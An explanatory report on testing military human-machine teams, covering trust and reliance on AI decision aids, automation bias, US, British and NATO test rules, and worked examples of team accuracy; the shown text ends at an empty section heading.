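# Testing human-machine teams and operator reliance in military AI systems

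## What it means to test a human-machine team

In military use, a human-machine team is one or more service members and an AI system that pursue the same goal, act on the same situation and coordinate their actions. The system might search imagery, identify vehicles or propose a route. It is an AI aid if it detects, recommends or acts for a human who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Testing the team means measuring how well the people and the aid do the job together, which depends heavily on when the people accept, check or ignore the aid's output.

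An operator is the service member who uses the AI aid in a mission, as distinct from the people who develop or test it. Suppose an operator watches drone video while a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) labels each vehicle as hostile or not hostile. The operator confirms or changes each label, and the result goes to a commander. If the classifier labels 90 vehicles in 100 correctly, the commander still can't tell from that figure how many of the reports are right, because they also depend on which labels the operator confirms or changes.

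### Trust and reliance

An operator's trust in a classifier is different from his or her reliance on it. Trust is the attitude that the aid is dependable in an uncertain or risky situation. Reliance is the behaviour of using the aid's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the operator says about trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) takes this distinction from a model in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

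Many factors can keep an operator's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. Lee and See mention self-confidence, workload (the demands of current tasks relative to the operator's mental, physical and time resources) and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next). A drone operator who distrusts the classifier may still confirm its labels because forty vehicles are waiting, while one who trusts it may work by hand if calling it up takes too long.

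Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and how well the aid performs in the current conditions. Lee and See also distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An operator who trusts a classifier that is right 95% of the time about as much as one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function of the aid and changes as its capability changes from moment to moment. For example, a classifier may be excellent on tanks in the open at noon and poor on trucks under trees at dusk. An operator whose trust matches its average performance trusts it too little at noon and too much at dusk, and a tester cannot detect either error by comparing one trust score with one accuracy figure.

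In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described how reliance can go wrong by distinguishing the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions; the term does not imply wrongdoing. Disuse is neglecting it. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the thing being detected is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, and a classifier flags all ten but also 5% of the rest. About 50 of its 60 alarms are then false, so an operator who dismisses every alarm is right about five times in six. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

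The Army was using the terms within a few years. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, started from the finding that operators often under-use some aids and rely too much on others. Lee and See connected the terms to trust, saying that too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers as an example of disuse.

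### Four outcomes

Research on AI advice now mostly uses narrower terms that apply to a single decision. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A tester can sort every decision into one of four categories: over-reliance, under-reliance, accepting correct advice, and rejecting wrong advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four in an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI aid that was right 75% of the time. The same counting method applies directly to drone video, although the task is very different. The percentages below are shares of all 3,840 decisions.

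| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct adherence: 54.2% | Detrimental override (under-reliance): 20.8% |
| **Aid is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance): 15.3% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

The participants made the right decision 63.9% of the time, but would have scored 75% if they had accepted every piece of advice. They were more likely to reject wrong advice (about 39% of it) than right advice (28%). But right advice was three times as common, so their overrides were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

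A little algebra shows why testers need all four cells. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy, *x* the share of its right labels that the operator accepts, and *y* the share of its wrong labels that the operator rejects. On a two-way choice the team's accuracy is

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*.

In the classifier example with *p* = 0.9, an operator who confirms every label has *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and the team scores 90%. In every hundred labels, a second operator corrects 8 of the 10 wrong ones but also changes 8 of the 90 right ones, so that team also scores 90%. If bad weather cuts the classifier's accuracy to 60%, the first team's score drops to 60%. The second team's score drops only to about 87%, provided the operator still accepts right labels and corrects wrong ones at the same rates. A good-weather test that recorded only final accuracy would have shown no difference between the two operators.

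Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the aid's mistakes. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw a fuller display, with separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications and an explanation of each. Mishra and colleagues found that these participants made the right decision more often than those who saw only the overall advice (66.9% against 61.8%), but caught fewer of the aid's mistakes (35.4% against 43.8%). They were mostly just agreeing with the aid more, which raises accuracy as long as the aid is right most of the time.

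A weakness of the four cells is that an operator can accept advice without relying on it. If the drone operator would have called the vehicle hostile anyway, confirming the label shows nothing about the classifier's influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them dealt with this by having people record their own answer, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the aid's, and count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the aid's right one and how often they kept a right answer when the aid's was wrong. This procedure has a drawback for military testing because it makes the operator study the vehicle before seeing the label, a step that an operator who has stopped checking would skip in service.

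Reliance in practice is also more complicated than accepting or rejecting an output, as Lee and See conceded about their own account. An operator may glance at the image, ask for a second drone pass or hold back the report. If the classifier chooses among ten vehicle types, an operator can also reject a wrong label and replace it with another wrong one.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise the more basic objection that calibration presupposes a known right answer and fixed goals and options. In their example, a hiker follows an AI's recommendation to take the shorter path, which is indeed shorter but has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. It is hard to say whether relying on the advice was appropriate. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Identifying a vehicle is such a problem, but deciding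 whether to strike it, wait, or keep the drone hidden is not. When an aid recommends courses of action, testers have no known right answers with which to fill in the four cells, so they have to use expert ratings of the decision or the mission's outcome, both of which are noisier.

### Automation bias and complacency

Two terms describe how operators come to over-rely on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. An operator shows this bias by reporting a vehicle as "hostile" because of the classifier's label, without looking at the vehicle. Complacency is reduced checking of an aid that has been reliable so far. For example, a complacent operator gradually stops scanning for vehicles that the classifier has failed to mark. The two overlap a good deal.

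The resulting errors are easier to tell apart than the states of mind. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka separates omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Her team had 80 undergraduates track a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

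On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. Whether the aid was worth having therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and in a weapon system, missing a threat and misidentifying a friend do very different amounts of harm.

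The same students estimated that the aid prompted them correctly about 81% of the time, when the actual figure was about 94%. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they relied on it too much during the twelve faulty events. (They gave their estimates afterwards, so the failures they had noticed may have lowered them.) Training to lower their trust would have made it less accurate. Lee and See report a similar mismatch from another laboratory, where people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

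### Testing the model, the system and the team

Testers can examine the drone classifier at three levels. To test the model, they run it on images whose correct labels they already know and count its errors, with no operator present. To test the integrated system, they add the camera, data link and display, and check, for instance, that the label appears on the right vehicle before the vehicle drives out of view. To test the team, they give operators that display and a mission, and score the reports that reach the commander. To tell whether the pairing helped, they also need comparison runs, some with operators working unaided and others with the classifier's labels reported unchanged. The team test should also include degraded mode, which is operation after the aid has failed, lost data or been switched off.

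Defence organisations divide testing in another way, by purpose. Developmental test takes place during design, to find and fix faults. Operational test puts typical users in realistic conditions, to judge whether the system works in its mission. In the US Air Force, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testers centre on safety of flight and also check technical specifications and compliance with the contract, while operational testers focus on tactics and operating concepts. Official guidance on AI follows the same split. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the second. (The department has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

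Model testing belongs in development, and testing of the human-machine team fits most naturally in operational testing. But if a program waits until then to put real operators in front of the display, it learns about over-reliance when the display, staffing and training plan are already expensive to change. Human-systems integration (HSI), the discipline in defence acquisition that fits a system's design, staffing and training to the people who will use it, is meant to involve operators earlier.

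### Kinds of evidence

Public information about these teams comes from very different kinds of sources. Acquisition rules establish what a program must test and who is responsible for the testing, but they cannot show whether a given program followed them or whether its operators did better as a result.

Theory, such as Lee and See's account of trust, explains how a team can fail even when each part of it works, which helps testers decide where to look. It does not give the size of the effect. The best source for that is a controlled experiment, which changes one thing and holds the rest steady, as Skitka did by giving the aid to only half her students. Such experiments are less realistic, however. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers.

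Program evaluations test the prototypes that a research or acquisition program funds, often over several rounds. These prototypes are closer to technology that a military might field than what most laboratory work tests. But the systems change between rounds, and the evaluators may have a stake in the program's success.

Surveys measure what operators think of an aid. They are cheap, reach many people and bring out complaints that computer logs do not record, such as a display being unreadable in sunlight. However, Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an aid appropriately, so a favourable survey does not rule out over-reliance.

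Field trials test an aid with its actual users in its actual surroundings. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons the researchers discovered only in the field. Such trials are good at revealing obstacles nobody thought to test for, but they are less good at showing what caused a result, because so much varies at once. In a military exercise, the testers also may not even know the correct label for every vehicle.

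Accidents and wartime incidents are the only evidence in which the stakes and the enemy are real. An investigation can reconstruct what the operator saw, how long he or she had to decide and which checks the crew skipped, which is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. It cannot establish how often that failure happens, because investigators examine cases in which an operator accepted a wrong label and people died, but hardly ever those in which an operator caught the error.

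## What defence acquisition rules require of human-systems testing

A US program manager who buys the drone classifier must follow two sets of rules about its operators. The rules on human-systems integration (HSI) apply to any equipment, from trucks to radios. The rules on testing AI are newer, and the main one dates from December 2024. Together they require the program to plan for its operators and evaluate how well those operators work with the classifier. Neither set specifies how many wrong labels an operator should catch.

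### From MANPRINT to DoD Instruction 5000.95

Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, in *Human Systems Integration*, trace the discipline to the US defence department's "total system approach", in which engineers optimise hardware, software and people together. The Army had such a program by 1986, called MANPRINT (manpower and personnel integration), which combined manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, system safety and health hazards. The Army later added soldier survivability.

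By 2017 the department-wide rules on human systems integration (HSI) were in Enclosure 7 of the main instruction on running acquisition programs, according to the Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration* page of that year. Under Enclosure 7, managers were to minimise design features that demand excessive cognitive skill, create workload-intensive tasks or lead to mission-critical errors. In April 2022 the department issued a separate instruction on HSI, DoD Instruction 5000.95. Its *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022), published a month later, gives advice on carrying out that instruction.

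The instruction's definition of HSI, which the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page reproduces, covers seven domains. Manpower is the number of people a system needs, and personnel is the aptitude and experience they must have. Training is how they learn the job. Human factors engineering fits displays and controls to human perception and thinking. Safety and occupational health deals with accidents and long-term harm. Force protection and survivability deals with keeping the crew alive under attack. Habitability deals with living and working conditions, such as the heat in a control cabin.

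The program manager must start planning for HSI early, continue it throughout the system's life, and weigh the domains against one another and the rest of the design to optimise total system performance and total ownership cost. Suppose two operators each check 20 labels in ten minutes, or 30 seconds a label. If the program cuts one post because the classifier saves labour, the remaining operator has 15 seconds a label. The saving appears under manpower, while the missed errors appear under human factors engineering only if the program measures them.

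None of the seven domains of human systems integration specifically covers over-reliance. A careful team could treat it as a problem of display design, training or staffing, but it is also possible to work through all seven domains without testing for it.

These duties fall on the government's program manager. The company that builds the classifier takes on HSI tasks through its contract, and SAE's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) provides a ready-made set. Each "shall" statement in the standard is numbered so that the buyer can tailor the list to the program, and the company has to meet only the ones the buyer keeps.

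### The operational test manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 sets the procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and for live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. Paragraph 3.3 lists what operational testers must evaluate, including eight items under the heading of human-machine integration.

Some of the eight would apply to almost any equipment. Testers must establish what the system, including the human, is supposed to do and what might prevent it. They must evaluate usability, the instructions that users receive, and the effectiveness and suitability of the teaming as a whole. Three other items come closer to the problem of reliance:

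- how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well
- whether confidence exists between the user and the system, including whether the user can interpret its decisions
- whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome

A tester could check the first of these by showing drone operators a scene, such as trucks under trees at dusk, and asking them to predict the classifier's label before it appears. For the last, the tester could plant wrong labels and measure the share that operators reject before the report goes out. This share is the *y* in the formula for team accuracy. No item separately covers operators rejecting correct labels, though a tester could include this under the effectiveness of teaming.

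The item on confidence is weaker. An operator who confirms every label may be very confident in the classifier, so finding confidence doesn't show that it is justified. Paragraph 3.3 of the manual also uses "workload" in an unusual sense, to mean how much work the system can handle. A separate general provision for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" covers the operator's burden.

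Every program must also have a test and evaluation master plan or an equivalent strategy, which sets out all of its testing. Paragraph 4.1 requires that document to "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy" but doesn't specify what the teaming strategy should contain. The same Department of Defense manual gives far more detail about data. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset and requires testers to keep one, the independent test set, away from the developers. A program could therefore have strict rules about the images used to test its classifier but a very thin plan for testing its operators, although a separate law requires typical users in operational tests.

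The manual's coverage of AI has a large gap. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because that is where test procedures are most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its choices, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department promised to update the manual when procedures for these technologies mature. The drone classifier is therefore covered, but a language model that drafts intelligence summaries is not. (The text is not entirely consistent on this point, since it also tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful *generated* content.)

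A program with a generative aid must still do operational testing. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* explains that DoD Instruction 5000.98, the manual's parent, covers all systems the department obtains through the defence acquisition system. (DOT&E is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the department cut by about half in 2025.) However, the manual's AI-specific items, including those on prediction, interpretation and unexpected behaviour, do not apply to the aid.

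### The CDAO framework

More specific guidance had existed since April 2024, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a framework for HSI testing of AI-enabled capabilities. It is one of four frameworks that CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page offers to people writing test strategies; the others cover models, systems integration and operational testing. The framework is not binding. CDAO complained in it that test plans often just list "surveys" and "interviews" as their methods. A plan of that kind could still be accepted as the teaming strategy that the manual required eight months later.

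CDAO identified 13 concepts that affect whether service members can use an AI aid well and arranged them by the stages of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making familiar to many officers. The Department of Defense summarised the recommended test for each in its 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems.

| Stage | Concept | What the tests should do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Find out how operators think the aid works and whether they can predict it |
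| | Boundary awareness | Check whether operators know the aid's limits |
| | Situation awareness | Use measures beyond self-report |
| | Objectivity of information | Compare its accuracy and uncertainty with what operators need |
| | Utility of information | Test whether it helps operators complete their tasks |
| | Interpretability of information | Test whether operators understand it during realistic spikes in workload |
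| | Explainable AI | Measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Measure trust across conditions and compare it with the aid's performance |
| | Emergence | Run free-play tests and follow up any unforeseen behaviour |
| | Workload | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Act | Function allocation | Make the program set out which tasks belong to people and which to the aid |
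| | Usability | Test each subsystem in development and the whole in operational testing |
| | Training quality | Assess it on representative service members |

The entry on trust and reliance calls for calibration, which is missing from the manual's item on confidence. The entry on training advises against testing with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, who may cope with a display that an ordinary operator could not.

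CDAO advises that test strategies should not commit to measuring situation awareness properly unless someone will provide the resources, which reflects how little programs spend on this work. It also found no off-the-shelf measures for explainable AI or emergence, and it called for new survey scales for several other concepts. Even a program that followed the framework fully would therefore have to develop some of its own tests.

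CDAO wanted operators to try the aid early in development and testing to continue after fielding, partly because people often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks. The manual also extends testing into service, but mainly when the system, its data or the threat changes. If a classifier stays the same for a year while its operators gradually stop checking it, the team has changed and its old test results may no longer hold.

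### Two guidebooks for developmental testing

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025. The February guidebook covers AI-enabled systems, with a focus on machine learning. It includes the 13 CDAO concepts and recommends testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development to avoid costly rework. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers military systems that act independently and physically, such as self-driving vehicles, and excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The February guidebook applies to the drone classifier, and both apply to a drone that steers itself.

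None of the three test documents covers a language model that recommends courses of action. The operational test manual excludes generative AI, the February guidebook leaves it to later releases, and the September guidebook leaves out decision aids. The omission is awkward because course-of-action aids are also the ones for which testers have no known right answers. The general HSI rules still apply to such an aid, and a program can choose to use the CDAO framework.

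The department conceded in its September guidebook that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't show how people and machines perform as partners. Reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex mission. Developers have few experienced operators of autonomous systems to learn from, and programs often have little money for measuring human performance.

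The guidebook organises some of its testing advice by how closely a person supervises the machine. If a human must approve each recommendation, testers should concentrate on whether the interface allows an informed decision. If a human only monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong, testers should check whether the system detects the problem and raises an alert, and whether the human responds effectively. If the system runs with no human oversight, testers should check whether it stays reliable and within the commander's intent. One system can move between these arrangements during a mission, so testers should also cover the transitions, as well as cases where the designers expected a human to intervene and nobody does.

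Including a human in the decision is not enough. The guidebook gives the example of missile defence, where a crew may have so little time that its members either trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it. Checking only that the crew has an approval button would not reveal this problem.

Mandatory reviews can also miss many safety problems. In one case in the guidebook, experts examined an aircraft's human-autonomy system after the required airworthiness and safety processes but before its flight test. They used system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding unsafe control actions and the situations that could cause them. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to the human might have been unsafe. Other findings concerned flight controls,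 so not all 50 issues were teaming failures. The department chose this case to illustrate the method's value, so it may not be typical.

The lack of pass marks in the rules is understandable when the measures are this immature. The guidebook adds another reason, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a rule required operators to catch 80% of wrong labels, a program could pass by planting only obvious errors in its tests. This is a fair argument against a universal pass mark, but a much weaker one against minimum content for the teaming strategy, such as a requirement to test operators on both right and wrong advice.

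### British and NATO practice

Britain calls the discipline human factors integration. The Ministry of Defence sets its rules for it in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 912, and Defence Standard 00-251 supplies requirements for contracts with industry. JSPs normally have a Part 1 of directions that defence staff must follow and a Part 2 of guidance. JSP 936 covers dependable AI, and its Part 1 appeared in November 2024. Like the United States, Britain has a general human factors rule for all equipment and a newer rule for AI.

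NATO's best-known text on the subject, its 2021 AI strategy, is more general. In it, the allies adopted principles of responsible use, one of which calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle gives testers a goal but no method for finding out whether an operator would notice the behaviour in time.

### What binds after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

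In the US, the military services and defence agencies must follow instructions and manuals, while guidebooks and frameworks are only advisory. DOT&E can approve exceptions to Manual 5000.101 for programs on its oversight list.

The rules on human-systems testing appear to still be in place, although the department has since reorganised much of the system around these documents. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, gives portfolio acquisition executives the authority to direct program outcomes, move money and adjust system features quickly. A new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, and the department amended its main acquisition instruction in April.

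DOT&E describes DoD Instruction 5000.98 as superseding Instruction 5000.89 for operational and live-fire testing. But the Department of War cited 5000.89 as its authority when it issued *DoW Manual 5000.103 Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), so the older instruction evidently still governs developmental testing.

| Document | Status | Latest sign of use |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 5000.95, on HSI | Binding | On the department's HSI page, May 2026 |
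| DoD Instruction 5000.98 and its manuals, on operational testing | Binding | On DOT&E's website, July 2026 |
| DoD Instruction 5000.89, on developmental testing | Binding | Authority for a new manual, February 2026 |
| HSI guidebook | Advisory | On the department's HSI page, May 2026 |
| CDAO framework | Advisory | On CDAO's website, July 2026 |
| AI-enabled systems guidebook | Advisory | In the university's change log, June 2026 |
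| Autonomous systems guidebook | Advisory | Published September 2025 |

It is less clear whether the exclusion of generative AI still stands. The exclusion is in the December 2024 text, and there is no clear public sign that the department has lifted it. The university's log, which runs to April 2026, shows no change to Instruction 5000.98 after December 2024, but it never listed Manual 5000.101, so it might not show an amendment to the manual either.

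The rules may become stricter about involving operators. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has recommended that the department revise its test policies to require ongoing input from end users. This would add to the HSI rules, under which a program can plan for its operators from the start without having any of them try the aid until late in development. The department agreed with seven of the GAO report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

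## Why testing the system alone misses team failures

Operators using the drone classifier can be less accurate than either the classifier or the operators alone. Separate scores for each therefore can't replace a team test, even when a program is short of time. The model test has shown how often the classifier labels vehicles correctly, and a few days with operators would show how often they are right without it, but those two scores aren't enough to predict how they will do together.

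### Worked examples

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of vehicles correctly and an operator working alone labels 80% correctly. When the operator reviews the classifier's labels, the operator rejects 15% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the operator keeps 765 of the 900 right labels and corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The team therefore labels 78.5% of vehicles correctly, which is less accurate than either the classifier or the operator alone.

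That calculation uses the two rejection rates, not the operator's 80%, and testers can measure those rates only by testing a person and the aid together. An operator who ignored the labels, and who found the vehicles the classifier mislabels no harder to identify than the rest, would reject 80% of the wrong labels. This operator rejects only 20%. Either the vehicles the classifier mislabels are also harder for the operator to identify, or the operator defers to the label.

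How often operators accept labels doesn't determine the team's score either. The operator in the example accepts 84.5% of them. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives limits showing that a team with that acceptance rate and a 90% accurate aid could score anywhere from 74.5% to 94.5%, depending on which labels the operator rejects. Rejecting the same number at random would give 77.6% on average, so this operator can barely tell good labels from bad.

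Improving the aid can also make the team worse. Suppose the operator accepts every right label from the 90% classifier and catches 60% of the wrong ones, so the team scores 96%. The developer then raises the classifier's accuracy to 95%, and the operator relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors. The team now scores 95.5%. The classifier makes half as many mistakes, but the number that reach the commander rises from 40 to 45 per thousand. The drop in checking has to be steep, because the team would still improve if the operator caught more than 20% of the errors.

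Like the earlier formula, these examples assume a choice between two options. They also treat every mistake as equally bad and keep the rejection rates constant throughout the mission. The second example assumes that the operator relaxes. Experiments are needed to show whether real operators do so, and by how much.

The operator improves on the aid only if corrections outnumber mistaken overrides. In the notation of the earlier formula, *y*/(1 − *x*) must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*). With an aid that is 75% accurate, the operator must reject wrong labels at more than 3 times the rate of right ones. The threshold rises to 9 times with a 90% aid and 99 times with a 99% aid. In Mishra and colleagues' study, used-car buyers managed about 1.4 times with a 75% aid.

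*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a more general limit. It considers two agents who each give a well-calibrated probability (events rated at 70% happen 70% of the time) and a fixed rule that combines the two numbers into one yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same agent, it will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. It does allow a guarantee against it in one arrangement, where one agent steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

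Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, looked for less accurate aids that make better teams. In their model, a person either accepts the aid's recommendation or solves the task themselves, which subtracts λ from the team's payoff. A right decision adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts β. A rational person whose own accuracy is *a* accepts whenever the aid's stated confidence is at least *a* − λ/(1 + β). They then trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, but the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 because the simulated person could safely accept more recommendations. On all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the actual payoff fell. The most accurate aid therefore isn't always the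 best teammate, but better ones were hard to find on realistic data.

### Where the losses come from

The formula takes the rejection rates as given. Several mechanisms can worsen these rates, and none of them shows up when testers run the classifier on stored images.

An operator can't correct a mistake that he or she also makes. Trucks under trees at dusk, for example, are hard for both the classifier and people to recognise. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), AI assistance helped less in the task where the AI's errors correlated most strongly with people's. Prompting a model to reason differently may not fix this. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026)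 tested this on language models making forecasts, and the models' errors mostly stayed positively correlated with people's.

The overlap can grow once people see the aid's output. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people's errors were more similar to the model's when it assisted them. Alberdi et al. (2009) describe an omission error in which an experienced radar operator misses a target that the aid hasn't marked, though he would have spotted it unaided. People may also mistake agreement for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the aid's evidence as independent of their own and so counts the shared part twice. Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect. When the aid's assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, participants who could see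 this caught 25.0% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who couldn't. The aid was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy.

Experiments on complacency have found that operators also tend to check less when an aid is nearly always right. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) cited evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and needs automatic alarms, but this leaves the question of who notices when an alarm fails.

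Some of this decline in checking is sensible. In Bansal and colleagues' model, an operator who is 80% accurate should accept any label with a stated confidence of 75% or more, if a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains and checking counts as a loss a tenth that size. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, but they didn't always notice when they had stopped checking. One realised it only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

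Bainbridge's central argument is that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, which are often the hard ones. Suppose 80% of vehicles are easy to identify, and an operator gets 85% of those right but only 60% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If a classifier handles the easy vehicles and passes on the rest, the operator's expected accuracy drops to 60%.

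Even that figure may not last, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge pointed out that operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less heavily loaded than normal. She worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, whose successors wouldn't have them. A classifier test that uses veteran imagery analysts could mislead in the same way, because later analysts may lack their skills. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three areas of technology three decades later and concluded that the ironies remained, even though the machines had become faster and more reliable.

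Monitoring the aid is also work, which planners may not have accounted for. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aiding because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A staffing estimate that counts only the labelling work the classifier saves would leave out the work of checking its output.

Some operators are responsible for an outcome without the authority or means to change it. For example, a drone operator may have to sign for every label but see only a cropped still image and be unable to order another pass. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a human can't reliably judge which of its decisions to accept. She described the resulting job as very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep the skills it requires.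 At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Operators can also misjudge where an aid fails. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which teams improved when people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though its accuracy stayed the same. Beliefs about a teammate may matter even when no AI is involved. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams did worse with an "AI" member that a human expert secretly controlled, and the gap widened as the task became harder.

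People can perform much worse when they misjudge an AI system's limits. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which people used AI predictions to judge whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when the accompanying data didn't support them.

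Finally, units use equipment in ways its designers never intended. A unit might point a classifier trained on desert roads at a crowded port because it has no other tool. The 90% score would no longer apply, and the operator would have no experience to help estimate a new one. The National Academies say fielded models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data. They also found that the Air Force had no standard process for integrating and testing AI. In Project Maven, one of their few examples, the service added AI capabilities for military imagery to larger systems already in the field.

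### Dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to the machine. A traditional method, the "Fitts list", gives each the tasks it does best, so a designer needs only separate test scores for people and the machine. Bainbridge, following earlier writers, considered this method inadequate because it leaves out how the two will work together and how the operator will stay skilled and motivated.

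Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield to see how much the allocation of tasks between human and AI matters. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies the road as clear or not, and a human or an AI picks the route. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with terrain. Singh and Szajnfarber compared about ten arrangements. In one, the human had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the AI could overrule the human when it was much more confident. In a third, the human and the AI split the classification by terrain.

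In a minefield simulation, changing only the human's role significantly changed travel time and the number of mines hit, even though technical performance stayed the same. The mixed teams' results didn't always fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone. Even enlarging the map, with the same density of mines, changed how some arrangements ranked. However, the simulated humans were software rules. One simulated approver required less confidence from the AI after each correct call and 20% more after hitting a mine. The results are good evidence that testers should treat the operator's role as a variable, but they can't show which role is best for real soldiers.

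### What the pooled experiments show

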